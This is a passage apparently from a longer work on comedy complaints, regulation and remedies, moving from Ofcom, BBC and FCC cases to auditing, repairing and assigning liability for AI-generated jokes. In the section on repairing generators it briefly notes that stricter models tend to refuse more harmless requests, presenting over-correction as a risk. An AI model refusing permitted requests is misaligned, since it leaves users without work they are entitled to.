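A listener who is still unhappy can go to Ofcom. *How Ofcom deals with BBC TV, radio and on demand complaints*, which Ofcom updated in November 2026, explains that people must normally complain to the BBC first. Ofcom may step in sooner if the BBC misses its deadlines, or in exceptional circumstances, such as when material is likely to incite crime or harm children. People who believe a programme treated them unfairly or invaded their privacy can go straight to Ofcom, as Andrew Sachs could have done under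 these rules after the BBC humiliated him.

Ofcom first decides whether the complaint raises a potentially substantive issue under its code. If it doesn't, Ofcom closes the complaint and records this in its fortnightly bulletin. If it does, Ofcom investigates and either finds the programme in breach or not in breach, or considers the matter resolved. It can also open an investigation when nobody has complained.

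### How many complaints succeed

Ofcom groups complaints about the same programme or issue into a case. In the year to March 2026, it received 65,968 complaints about broadcasting standards, which it grouped into 8,544 cases, according to its annual report for that year. It referred 28 of those cases for investigation. It completed 25 investigations that year, including some it had begun earlier, and found 14 breaches.

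| Subject | Complaints | Cases | Investigations | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 46,408 | 4,471 | 7 | 5 |
| Offence | 48,924 | 4,558 | 6 | 2 |
| Protection of children | 2,939 | 680 | 3 | 2 |
| Due impartiality | 5,285 | 1,491 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 2,113 | 1,232 | 9 | 6 |

Some cases fall under more than one subject, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

Ofcom makes nearly all of its decisions at the first assessment, which took an average of 6.7 working days. It completed 25 investigations and found in only one that the programme had not broken the code. It dropped four others and treated six as resolved. The investigations took an average of 67.7 working days, against a target of 50.

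The BBC did well at this stage. Ofcom received 1,648 complaints about BBC programmes and sent back 1,486 because the complainants hadn't finished the BBC's own complaints process. It found that none of the rest warranted further action.

Ofcom's annual report for 2024/25 gives 72,442 complaints, 57 completed investigations and 33 breaches. A year later, complaints had fallen by 9% and breaches by more than half, so the two don't change in proportion. The low number of breaches could mean that broadcasters rarely break the rules or that Ofcom is lenient, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

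The number of complaints doesn't measure how many programmes upset people. Ofcom received 36,908 complaints in 2022/23, and the annual total had risen by 79% by 2025/26. Over the same period the number of cases fell slightly, from 8,725 to 8,544, so more people were complaining about roughly the same number of things.

### Melvin and the weekly mail

At NBC in the 1950s, Stockton Helffrich read viewers' letters to find out what the public wanted in its living rooms. In a magazine profile reprinted in Radio Age, he said television had already drawn more complaints than 35 years of radio. In one typical day's mail, a mother complained that the lower-case lettering on Perry Como's show was spoiling her son's education. A viewer objected to *Richard III* because the villain had a deformity. Another mother pleaded, for her son's sake, that not every fool on television be called Melvin. Helffrich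 immediately sent a directive about the name to every producer and director at the network.

This seems to go against NBC's own policy. Radio Age had earlier explained that some letters expressed isolated points of view that "cannot be allowed to influence programming" for the majority. Few views could be more isolated than that of Melvin's mother. But she was right, and a comedy writer loses nothing by calling a fool Norman instead, though that name could draw the same complaint. Meeting the objection to *Richard III* would have meant not showing the play. Helffrich apparently considered what each letter asked for and what the program would lose by making the change, which is a better method than waiting for a hundred people to agree.

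The Melvin letter also shows that complaints can reveal problems that script review can't. A reviewer reading one sketch had no reason to question the name, but several writers had chosen the same one, and a boy called Melvin was well placed to notice. Generators also tend to reuse certain names and jokes, and they can repeat them far more often than NBC's writers did. A company that received a similar letter could count how often each name was given to a fool in last month's output, then instruct the generator to vary the names.

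Helffrich's remedies did not always work the first time. After a parent objected that some gowns on television were "almost topless", he suggested that female performers bring a spare gown. When this failed, he had directors use harsh overhead lighting to flatten the view. NBC could check whether a fix worked by watching the next show, and an AI company should check its model's output again after changing an instruction.

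### Why the number of complaints settles little

The FCC counted about 14,000 indecency complaints in 2002 and about 1.4 million in 2004, the year the singer Janet Jackson's breast was exposed during the Super Bowl half-time show. The increase was far larger than any change in what was broadcast. The trade magazine Mediaweek reported an FCC estimate that one campaign group, the Parents Television Council, was behind 99.8% of the complaints in 2003. Its supporters could send a complaint through its website.

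The council's defenders could fairly reply that its supporters were real people, and that joining a group doesn't make an objection insincere. Small minorities may also need a campaign group before anyone listens to them about a slur. But when supporters all send the same complaint about a scene, the regulator learns nothing new about the scene from the thousandth copy. The number of copies mostly measures how well the group can mobilise people.

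Campaigners can also complain about a programme before seeing it. In January 2005 BBC Two showed *Jerry Springer: The Opera*, a musical in which Jesus and the Devil confront each other on a talk show. Christian groups campaigned against it, and tens of thousands of people complained to the BBC before the broadcast. Ofcom received more than 16,000 complaints and cleared the programme that May. It accepted that the show was a satire on fame and celebrity culture, and that its religious figures were products of the main character's imagination. Complainants who knew only the premise could not have taken that context into account.

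Viewers can produce a large number of complaints without a campaign group. *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show*, by Walsh, Perkins and Modell, reports that Ofcom received 33,108 complaints between January and August 2025. More than half were about ITV's dating show *Love Island*, and Ofcom rejected all of those. A popular show with villains and a lively online following will attract complaints even if it breaks no rules.

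The same researchers found that Bob Vylan's set accounted for 52% of the 9,602 complaints the BBC received in those months. Nearly three quarters of all the BBC's complaints alleged a lack of impartiality. The ECU cleared the BBC of bias over the set but found that it had broken the rules on harm and offence. Many of these complainants had probably noticed a real fault but mislabelled it as bias, so an investigator who considered only bias would have missed it.

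The BBC tells readers of its complaints reports that the number of complaints is "not an indication of how serious an issue is". This statement appears in its report for 6–19 June 2022 and again in 2026. British law supports the same conclusion, because Ofcom has to apply the public's standards, and people who complain are not a representative sample of the public.

A regulator that waited for many complaints before acting would also let too much through. It would have ignored one man's complaint about George Carlin, which led to a Supreme Court case, and the two complaints the BBC initially received about Russell Brand and Jonathan Ross.

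A sudden rise in complaints is still a good reason to look at a programme quickly, especially if the complainants saw it and describe it in their own words. An AI company could use complaint numbers to decide which jokes its staff examine first, and ignore them when deciding whether a joke broke the rules. Otherwise, a few hundred organised users could get any subject removed from its comedy.

### When the complaint is about copying

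In the autumn of 2026 the comedian George Brett Olson realised that an AI-generated woman called Tiffany Sloan was telling his jokes on Instagram, including one about AI taking everyone's jobs. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* reported in October that the account had copied his movements and the colour of his outfit. The account sent viewers to an OnlyFans page selling adult content, and apparently did not break the terms of service of Meta, Instagram's owner.

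Olson says Meta did not respond to his many attempts to report the videos, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta announces "Content Protection" for comedians robbed by AI* (2026). Julia Jasunas, another comedian whose material the scammers used, told the comedy site Chortle she felt "completely unsupported by the platform", as Richardson reported.

These complaints were about copying, so they didn't depend on anyone finding the jokes offensive. An investigator handling one needs a dated recording that shows who told the joke first, and has no use for context or public standards. A company that puts reports of theft and offence in the same queue may reject a valid theft claim because the joke is harmless.

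On 17 November Instagram announced Content Protection, which alerts eligible creators when it finds videos that visually match theirs. Creators can then track a copy, add a link to the original or hide it from viewers. This should help with simple reposts, but it may miss accounts like Tiffany Sloan's, which replace the comedian's picture. Meta is testing a separate tool that looks for copied scripts and jokes, so far with a small number of creators.

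Under Content Protection, the person with the grievance decides what happens to the copy. This saves time and seems fair when the copy is exact. It would be risky for jokes that are only similar, because comedians often think of the same joke about the same news story. If Meta extends the script tool to everyone, somebody other than the first comedian should decide the doubtful cases.

### A joke with one witness

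Thousands of people heard *Call Jonathan Pie*, so a listener who missed a word could ask someone else about it, and the BBC could play the recording. When a chatbot writes a joke for one user, nobody else sees it, so if that user complains, the company has only the user's account of the joke unless it kept a copy.

Running the same request again usually won't reproduce the joke, because most generators choose their words partly at random and the company may have replaced the model since. A screenshot is better evidence, but users can edit it or crop out the request that led to the joke.

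To investigate properly, the company needs a record that contains:

- the joke exactly as the user received it, including any picture or sound
- the user's request and the conversation before it
- the instructions that set the generator's persona and limits
- the versions of the generator, the reviewing model and the rules
- the reviewing model's verdict, and the name of anyone who approved the joke

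The right response to a complaint depends on what the user asked for, whether the reviewing model flagged the joke, and whether a person approved it. A cruel joke about baldness is a mistake if the user asked for a birthday greeting, and much less of one if he asked for a roast about his hair. If the model flagged the joke and a person approved it anyway, the company should talk to that person. If the model passed it, the company should test whether the current version still would.

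With such records, complaining to an AI company could be easier than complaining to the BBC. A button beside the joke could send its reference number, so the user wouldn't have to supply a title, date, time and channel. The company could also save the record at once, before routine deletion. It would still need someone who hadn't worked on the comedy to handle appeals, as the ECU does at the BBC.

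A complaints process for machine-generated comedy would need to work faster, however. In ten working days, usually two weeks, a company producing 100,000 jokes a day would release about 1.4 million. Ofcom receives nearly eight complaints per case on average, so the number of complaints often indicates the size of a problem. A joke told privately might produce one complaint, or none, even if the generator has told versions of it thousands of times. The company should therefore search for similar jokes it has told to others before replying to a user.

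Complaints are hardest to collect from people who never see the joke. A user who asks for something vicious about a colleague is unlikely to report it, and the colleague doesn't know it exists. The town councillor with the unusual walk might never know about a joke either. A company could let people ask whether it has made jokes about them, but answering in detail would expose other users' conversations. It could instead search the records itself, correct anything that broke its rules, and tell the councillor only that it had found and dealt with a problem.

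### Checking the jokes nobody reports

Since December 2025, Ofcom has had a duty to review a representative sample of decisions by the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit (ECU) that complainants have not already sent to it. Ofcom's protocol for these reviews says the idea came from a government review of the BBC that called for stronger outside scrutiny of the ECU. If Ofcom saw only the cases that persistent complainants brought to it, it could not tell how well the ECU treated everyone else.

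An AI company could use the same method by having people judge a random sample of 3,000 of its released jokes each month. If they found no breaches, the company could be 95% confident that the true breach rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose exactly 1 joke in 1,000 is a breach. The chance that a random joke is acceptable is then 0.999, so the chance that all 3,000 are acceptable is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. At any higher breach rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When a random sample contains no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate.

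At 100,000 jokes a day, a breach rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 100 breaches a day. One breach in the sample would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630. In the earlier worked example, the reviewing model released about 94,000 jokes a day, including 50 unacceptable ones it had missed. A sample of 3,000 of those jokes would contain one or two misses on average, but about one in five such samples would contain none.

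The limit also holds only if the auditors recognise every breach they read. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample supports a limit of about 1 in 800. Reading 3,000 jokes at two minutes each would take 100 hours, and auditors will miss some breaches as they tire. The company could check how many they catch by mixing in jokes that other people have already judged unacceptable.

A low overall breach rate can hide a high rate on a particular subject. If 2% of the jokes are about race, the sample will contain about 60 of them, and finding no breach among those 60 shows only that the breach rate for jokes about race is probably below 5%. Extra random samples from the riskier subjects would give more precise estimates. The company should also start a new audit whenever it replaces the generator.

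### The privacy cost of keeping records

A company that runs a public AI channel can record the output without invading viewers' privacy. A chatbot's records are much more sensitive, because people ask for jokes about their divorces, illnesses and managers. They might be horrified to learn that a stranger was reading the conversation to check whether a joke was acceptable. Thieves could also steal the records, and a court might order the company to hand them over.

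A company would do better to base how long it keeps conversations on a deadline for complaints than to keep everything indefinitely, even though storage is cheap. If it copied the BBC's deadline of 30 working days, it could delete most conversations after six weeks and keep only those that users had reported or auditors had selected. Some people would discover a problem too late to complain. The BBC accepts this drawback too, although it makes exceptions for good reasons.

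The company could keep a digital fingerprint of each joke for longer. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the exact text, and it is very difficult to turn back into the joke. If a user later sent in a saved copy, the company could calculate its fingerprint and confirm that the generator had written those words. But changing one comma would produce a different code, and fingerprints would be useless for an audit because the auditors couldn't read the jokes.

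Auditors don't need to know who the user is, so the company should remove account details before they see a joke. But it can't safely remove every name from the text. A joke about "Karen from the Leeds office" may identify both Karen and her colleague, but an auditor who sees only "a woman" can't tell that the target is a real private person.

Letting users opt out of audits would respect their privacy, but it would weaken the result. People who ask for the nastiest material have the most reason to opt out, so the remaining sample would probably look better than the service is. The company could still offer the choice if it reported how many people opted out and applied the result only to those who didn't. If a third of users opted out, a clean sample of 3,000 would support no claim about the jokes those users received.

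## Correcting, withdrawing and punishing after release

After an unacceptable joke airs, the broadcaster has to decide whether to correct or withdraw it, and a regulator may have to decide whether to punish the broadcaster. A company that uses a generator also has to keep the system from writing the joke again, because deleting the joke doesn't prevent that.

### From an apology to a lost licence

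The main remedies, roughly from mildest to most severe, are these:

| Remedy | Who can impose it in Britain | Who can impose it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or correction | The broadcaster, or Ofcom by ordering a correction | The broadcaster |
| Edit | The broadcaster | The broadcaster |
| Withdrawal | The broadcaster, or Ofcom by forbidding a repeat | The network, or a local station that refuses to carry the show |
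| Published finding | Ofcom, or the BBC's complaints unit for BBC programmes | The FCC |
| Fine | Ofcom | The FCC |
| Action against a licence | Ofcom, though not against the BBC or Channel 4 | The FCC |

The order is approximate. Ofcom can fine the BBC at most £250,000, and the money comes from the households that pay the licence fee. The £150,000 fine over the Brand and Ross broadcast probably hurt the BBC less than the resignations did.

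An editor can trim a sketch from an online catalogue in an afternoon and may never have to explain it, whereas a regulator has to follow a procedure before it punishes anyone and normally publishes its reasons. Editing is therefore the most convenient remedy and the easiest to misuse.

### Eleven missing sketches

*That Mitchell and Webb Look*, a BBC sketch show starring David Mitchell and Robert Webb, ran from 2006 to 2010. In September 2026 the BBC put all four series on iPlayer for the show's 20th anniversary, and The Times reported that 11 sketches were missing. Bennett (2026), in *BBC pulls blackface sketches from That Mitchell and Webb Look*, describes several of them:

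- English Civil War re-enactors update their hobby by restaging a clash in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Mitchell and Webb play them in blackface and agree to stop at the first sign of racism, which comes as soon as Webb produces a machete.
- A parody of makeover shows features a woman in a burqa. The two comedians then discuss whether the sketch was offensive, and Mitchell takes off the burqa to reveal blackface.
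- In two sketches, a shopper meets an apparently indigenous tribe living secretly in a garden centre and speaking broken English.
- A spoof news report from 2008 uses a picture of the presenter Jimmy Savile, whose sexual abuse of children became public only after his death.

The BBC said it had consulted the programme makers and included the sketches that "still work today". Bennett points out that the statement doesn't make clear whether the comedians themselves agreed to the cuts.

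Dom Joly, who created the prank show *Trigger Happy TV*, called the cuts "classic BBC overkill" because Mitchell and Webb plainly had no racist intent. Evans (2026) objects in *Mitchell and Webb blackface censorship is cultural cowardice* that some of the missing sketches satirised racism, and that viewers could decide for themselves what works and fast-forward through the rest on iPlayer. The producer Jimmy Mulville also worried about where such cuts might lead, but he thought the blackface was a problem.

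The objection is strongest for the re-enactors, because the joke is on two men who think a promise to stop at the first sign of racism makes their costumes acceptable. But the sketch needs the blackface to make its point, so a viewer who finds blackface hurtful has to watch it to get the joke. The garden-centre tribe is harder to defend on these grounds, because it has no obvious target apart from the tribe. The Savile sketch has nothing to do with prejudice. It was a throwaway joke that became unpleasant after the public learned something terrible about him.

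The BBC gave one explanation for all 11 cuts, so viewers can't tell which of these reasons applied to which sketch. Some viewers could also watch the show uncut on Sky's streaming service Now TV, which added a caption about the "standards and attitudes of its time". The caption warns people and leaves the satire intact, but it doesn't suit the Savile sketch, since attitudes to child abuse haven't changed much since 2008.

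The BBC was right to look at the sketches again. Under its rule on reusing racist or discriminatory language, an old approval isn't enough in a new setting. iPlayer is a new setting for a show from 2006, because people can now find it at any hour, beside this year's programmes. Ofcom's research also suggests that audiences have become less tolerant of discriminatory language. Strictly, the rule covers only words, but the same reasoning applies to costumes. The BBC's statement about the cuts didn't mention the rule.

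A fresh justification means asking again whether the material is justified, and it may still be. If the BBC had written two sentences on each of the 11 sketches, it would have had to say what the re-enactors were making fun of. It might then have kept the re-enactor sketch, with a caption before it, and cut the others.

### Cuts nobody noticed, and a withdrawal for another reason

A week later, newspapers found that the BBC had also cut material from *Horrible Histories*, a children's sketch show. Craig (2026) reports in *BBC responds to Horrible Histories iPlayer episode cuts* that at least seven sketches or scenes were missing, along with a whole episode. One of the missing sketches had white actors in darker make-up playing ancient Incas or Egyptians. The missing episode explained Roman slavery through a parody of an airline flight and showed Victorian child workers seeking compensation.

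The BBC replied that it had made these edits seven years earlier, with the programme makers, to meet its guidelines for children's programmes. This is a better explanation than the one it gave for Mitchell and Webb, because it refers to specific rules and a specific audience. An eight-year-old may well miss an irony that an adult would catch. But the BBC's reply doesn't explain why a whole episode had to be removed, when a children's history programme ought to cover slavery and child labour.

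Apparently hardly anyone noticed the cuts for seven years, so the BBC was unlikely to hear from viewers if any cut was unnecessary.

Only part of the history of *Little Britain* fits the same pattern. Hibbs (2026), in *BBC cuts Mitchell and Webb comedy sketches from iPlayer*, recounts that the BBC removed the show in 2020 because times had changed, and brought it back in 2022 after its two stars had edited out the blackface. In November 2026 the BBC withdrew it again because of allegations about the conduct of one of those stars, David Walliams, who denies any wrongdoing. Bennett (2026) reports in *BBC pulls Little Britain* that the BBC was reviewing everything on its platforms that Walliams had written or appeared in, and that it also removed an episode of *Doctor Who* in which he guest-starred.

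We therefore cannot tell from the November withdrawal whether the sketches are acceptable. A reviewing model trained on a list of withdrawn programmes would wrongly learn that the *Doctor Who* episode contained something offensive. An AI company should record a reason for every removal, with separate codes for a change in standards, a change in the facts, a legal claim and a problem with a person. It should train its reviewing model only on the removals that were about the joke.

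### The FCC and ABC

A regulator that can punish a broadcaster for a bad joke can also punish it for a joke the government dislikes. ABC, which is owned by Disney, has been in a dispute of this kind with the FCC since September 2025.

After the political activist Charlie Kirk was murdered, Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts ABC's late-night show, said in a monologue that Donald Trump's supporters were trying to portray the accused man as anything other than one of their own. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, criticised the remark on a podcast and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Within hours Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many local ABC stations, said they would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a takeover at the time. Carr denied making a threat and said the stations had made their own decisions. Kimmel was back on ABC in less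 than a week.

The show went off the air even though the FCC had made no finding, issued no fine and imposed none of the remedies in the table.

In February 2026 the FCC opened an inquiry into *The View*, an ABC talk show that mixes entertainment with political interviews, after a Senate candidate appeared on it. American stations that give airtime to one candidate must offer the same to rivals, but genuine news programmes are exempt. *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026) reports that ABC relies on a 2002 FCC decision that gave the show this exemption. FCC chair Brendan Carr has indicated that he will argue the show doesn't qualify. In July ABC pointed out that most of the 77,000 public comments supported it, but the number of comments, like the number of complaints, doesn't settle whether the exemption applies. *'The View' throttles back political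 candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reports that the show had already cut the number of candidates it invited by then.

Carr took the most serious step in the spring of 2026, when he ordered early licence reviews for the eight television stations ABC owns. None of the licences was due for renewal before 2028. The order came one day after Trump called for Kimmel to be fired (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

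The FCC argues that the reviews have nothing to do with jokes. *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the agency was investigating whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated against people, and that it says it needed early renewal to get information. It denies that the investigation was a pretext. A broadcaster that discriminated in its hiring shouldn't escape investigation because it employs a comedian the president dislikes.

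ABC sued in August, arguing that the reviews are retaliation for programmes the president has criticised, and that an inquiry into hiring could not justify putting eight licences at risk. The FCC's case is weakest on proportion and timing.

On 25 November US District Judge Loren AliKhan issued a preliminary ruling blocking the reviews while the case continues. She wrote that it was "not a close case", that ABC was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim, and that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also reasoned that losing a licence is an "existential" penalty, so merely starting the process could frighten a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness" into silence, according to Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026). The FCC called the ruling wrong on the facts and the law. As of 30 November, Carr planned to appeal,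 according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026).

An AI comedy company doesn't need an FCC licence, so nobody can threaten to take one away. But it may depend on an app store, a payment company and its model supplier, and officials could pressure any of them. A private supplier that dropped the company for its own reasons wouldn't violate the First Amendment, which restrains only the government.

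Giving in would also be much harder to see. When ABC suspended Kimmel, it was national news by the next morning. An AI company could stop its generator from joking about the president by adding one line to a prompt, and there would be no performer to walk off or give interviews. To make it harder to give in unnoticed, the company could publish every request it receives from an official and every change to its rules on political figures. Outsiders could also test the generator each week by requesting the same joke about leaders of different parties and comparing the results.

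### Repairing the generator

Cutting a sketch removes it from a broadcaster's service, but Twitch's 14-day suspension of "Nothing, Forever" did not change the model that had written the transphobic routine. The show's makers had to change the system themselves.

A company should first find out which part of its system failed, because each part needs a different repair:

- **The prompt.** If the instructions encouraged the joke, someone can rewrite them in minutes. A persona described as "savage" may need only a sentence about whom it should leave alone. The generator may not always follow the new instruction, particularly late in a long conversation.
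- **The scorer.** If the generator wrote five endings and the scorer picked the cruel one, the company should change how it ranks them.
- **The reviewing model.** A corrected filter can stop similar jokes, but the generator will keep writing them, and each one is another chance for a miss.
- **The generator itself.** Further training can make a model less likely to write the joke at all. It is slower, it can change the model's behaviour on other subjects, and an operator that rents its model may have to ask the supplier to do it.

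Sometimes none of these is at fault. The joke about the town councillor's walk got through because nobody had given the system any information about his illness. Retraining the generator to avoid jokes about councillors would make its political comedy worse and still not supply that information.

The company then has to check that the repair hasn't gone too far. *SSP-Bench* found that stricter models also tend to refuse more harmless requests, so over-correction is likely.

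Suppose a comedy channel has released several jokes that mock a character for stammering. Its staff collect 200 unacceptable jokes about disability and 200 acceptable ones that look similar, such as the wheelchair user's restaurant story. They run all 400 through the system before the repair, and again after each of two possible repairs. These figures are invented:

| | Unacceptable jokes released | Acceptable jokes released |
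|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 60 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| "Never joke about disability" | 5 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| "Never make the disability the only joke" | 12 of 200 | 180 of 200 |

The ban does best in the middle column, the one that complaints measure, but it also blocks more acceptable jokes, which are far more common in real output. If the generator writes 20 acceptable jokes for every unacceptable one, it will write 2,000 acceptable jokes alongside every 100 unacceptable ones. The ban would release two or three of the unacceptable jokes and 1,200 of the acceptable ones, while the narrower instruction would release six and 1,800. The ban would therefore stop about four more unacceptable jokes but block 600 more acceptable ones.

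Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. The company might reasonably accept the loss for jokes about a real child's disability, but the narrower instruction is probably better for a sitcom waiter with a stammer.

The staff who write the repair shouldn't see the 400 test jokes beforehand, or they will write an instruction that fits those jokes and little else. They should also run tests on subjects unrelated to the complaint and on the backup model.

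A broadcaster's apology reaches whoever happens to be watching, but if a chatbot has falsely told 300 users that a real dentist lost his licence, the company can send a correction to those 300 people. It should do this for false statements of fact. If a joke was cruel but not false, another message would mostly remind people of it, and the company would do better to apologise to the person the joke hurt.

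### Who is legally answerable

A machine-made joke may involve four parties: the developer that trained the model, the operator that built a comedy service on it, the platform that carried the result, and the user who asked for it. The law in Britain, the EU and the US divides responsibility among them according to what is wrong with the joke, not through any single statute.

If the joke is only offensive, usually nobody is liable. Ofcom's test of generally accepted standards applies to broadcasters, so it would cover an AI channel with a British television licence but not a chatbot. In the US, the First Amendment protects most offensive jokes. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a preacher could not collect damages for a crude parody of him unless it contained a false statement of fact, made with knowledge that it was false or with reckless disregard for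 the truth.

A real councillor falsely accused of taking bribes in a joke could sue for libel in England if the joke caused serious harm to his reputation, which would be hard to prove if only one user had read it. Under the Defamation Act 2013 he would normally have to sue the author, editor or publisher before anyone else. The likely defendants are therefore an operator that put the joke on its own channel and a user who posted it. It is less clear how the act applies to a developer whose model wrote the words, since the act was written with human authors in mind.

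Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act strongly protects American platforms, but only for material that somebody else provided. It probably protects a platform that hosts another company's clip, but probably not a company whose own model wrote the joke, because that company helped to create the material. The company may still win on other grounds. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a libel claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The court considered OpenAI's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the statement hadn't believed it. An AI comedy company could also argue that its audience expected jokes, although this won't help with a joke that relies on the accusation being true.

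In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for illegal material that users upload, provided the platform acts quickly once it knows about the material. The AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake, meaning realistic fake footage of a real person, to disclose that it is artificial. For obviously satirical work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment is enough. People who post fake Conan O'Brien interviews for European viewers would need to label them, but the act sets no standard of taste. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, also cover software. They allow compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property, so someone who was only embarrassed couldn't claim under them.

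Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom has confirmed that the act treats AI-made material shared by users the same as anything else they post. Chatbots that talk to one person at a time and don't search the web largely fell outside the act, but in February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Under the act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

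Where the law leaves a choice, the operator should usually be held responsible first, because it chose the persona, wrote the comedy rules and knows the audience. Radio 2 likewise remained responsible for a show it had handed to an outside company. The developer should be responsible for faults the operator couldn't have found, such as those introduced by an unannounced model update, and its contract with the operator should require notice of updates. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing a libel and then posts it deserves most of the blame.

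Holding the operator responsible first works badly when the operator is one person with a streaming account and no money. The councillor could win his case and collect nothing, while the clip stayed online. He would have to rely on the platform to take it down, so platforms need a quick way for the people in a joke to report it, whether or not they have an account.
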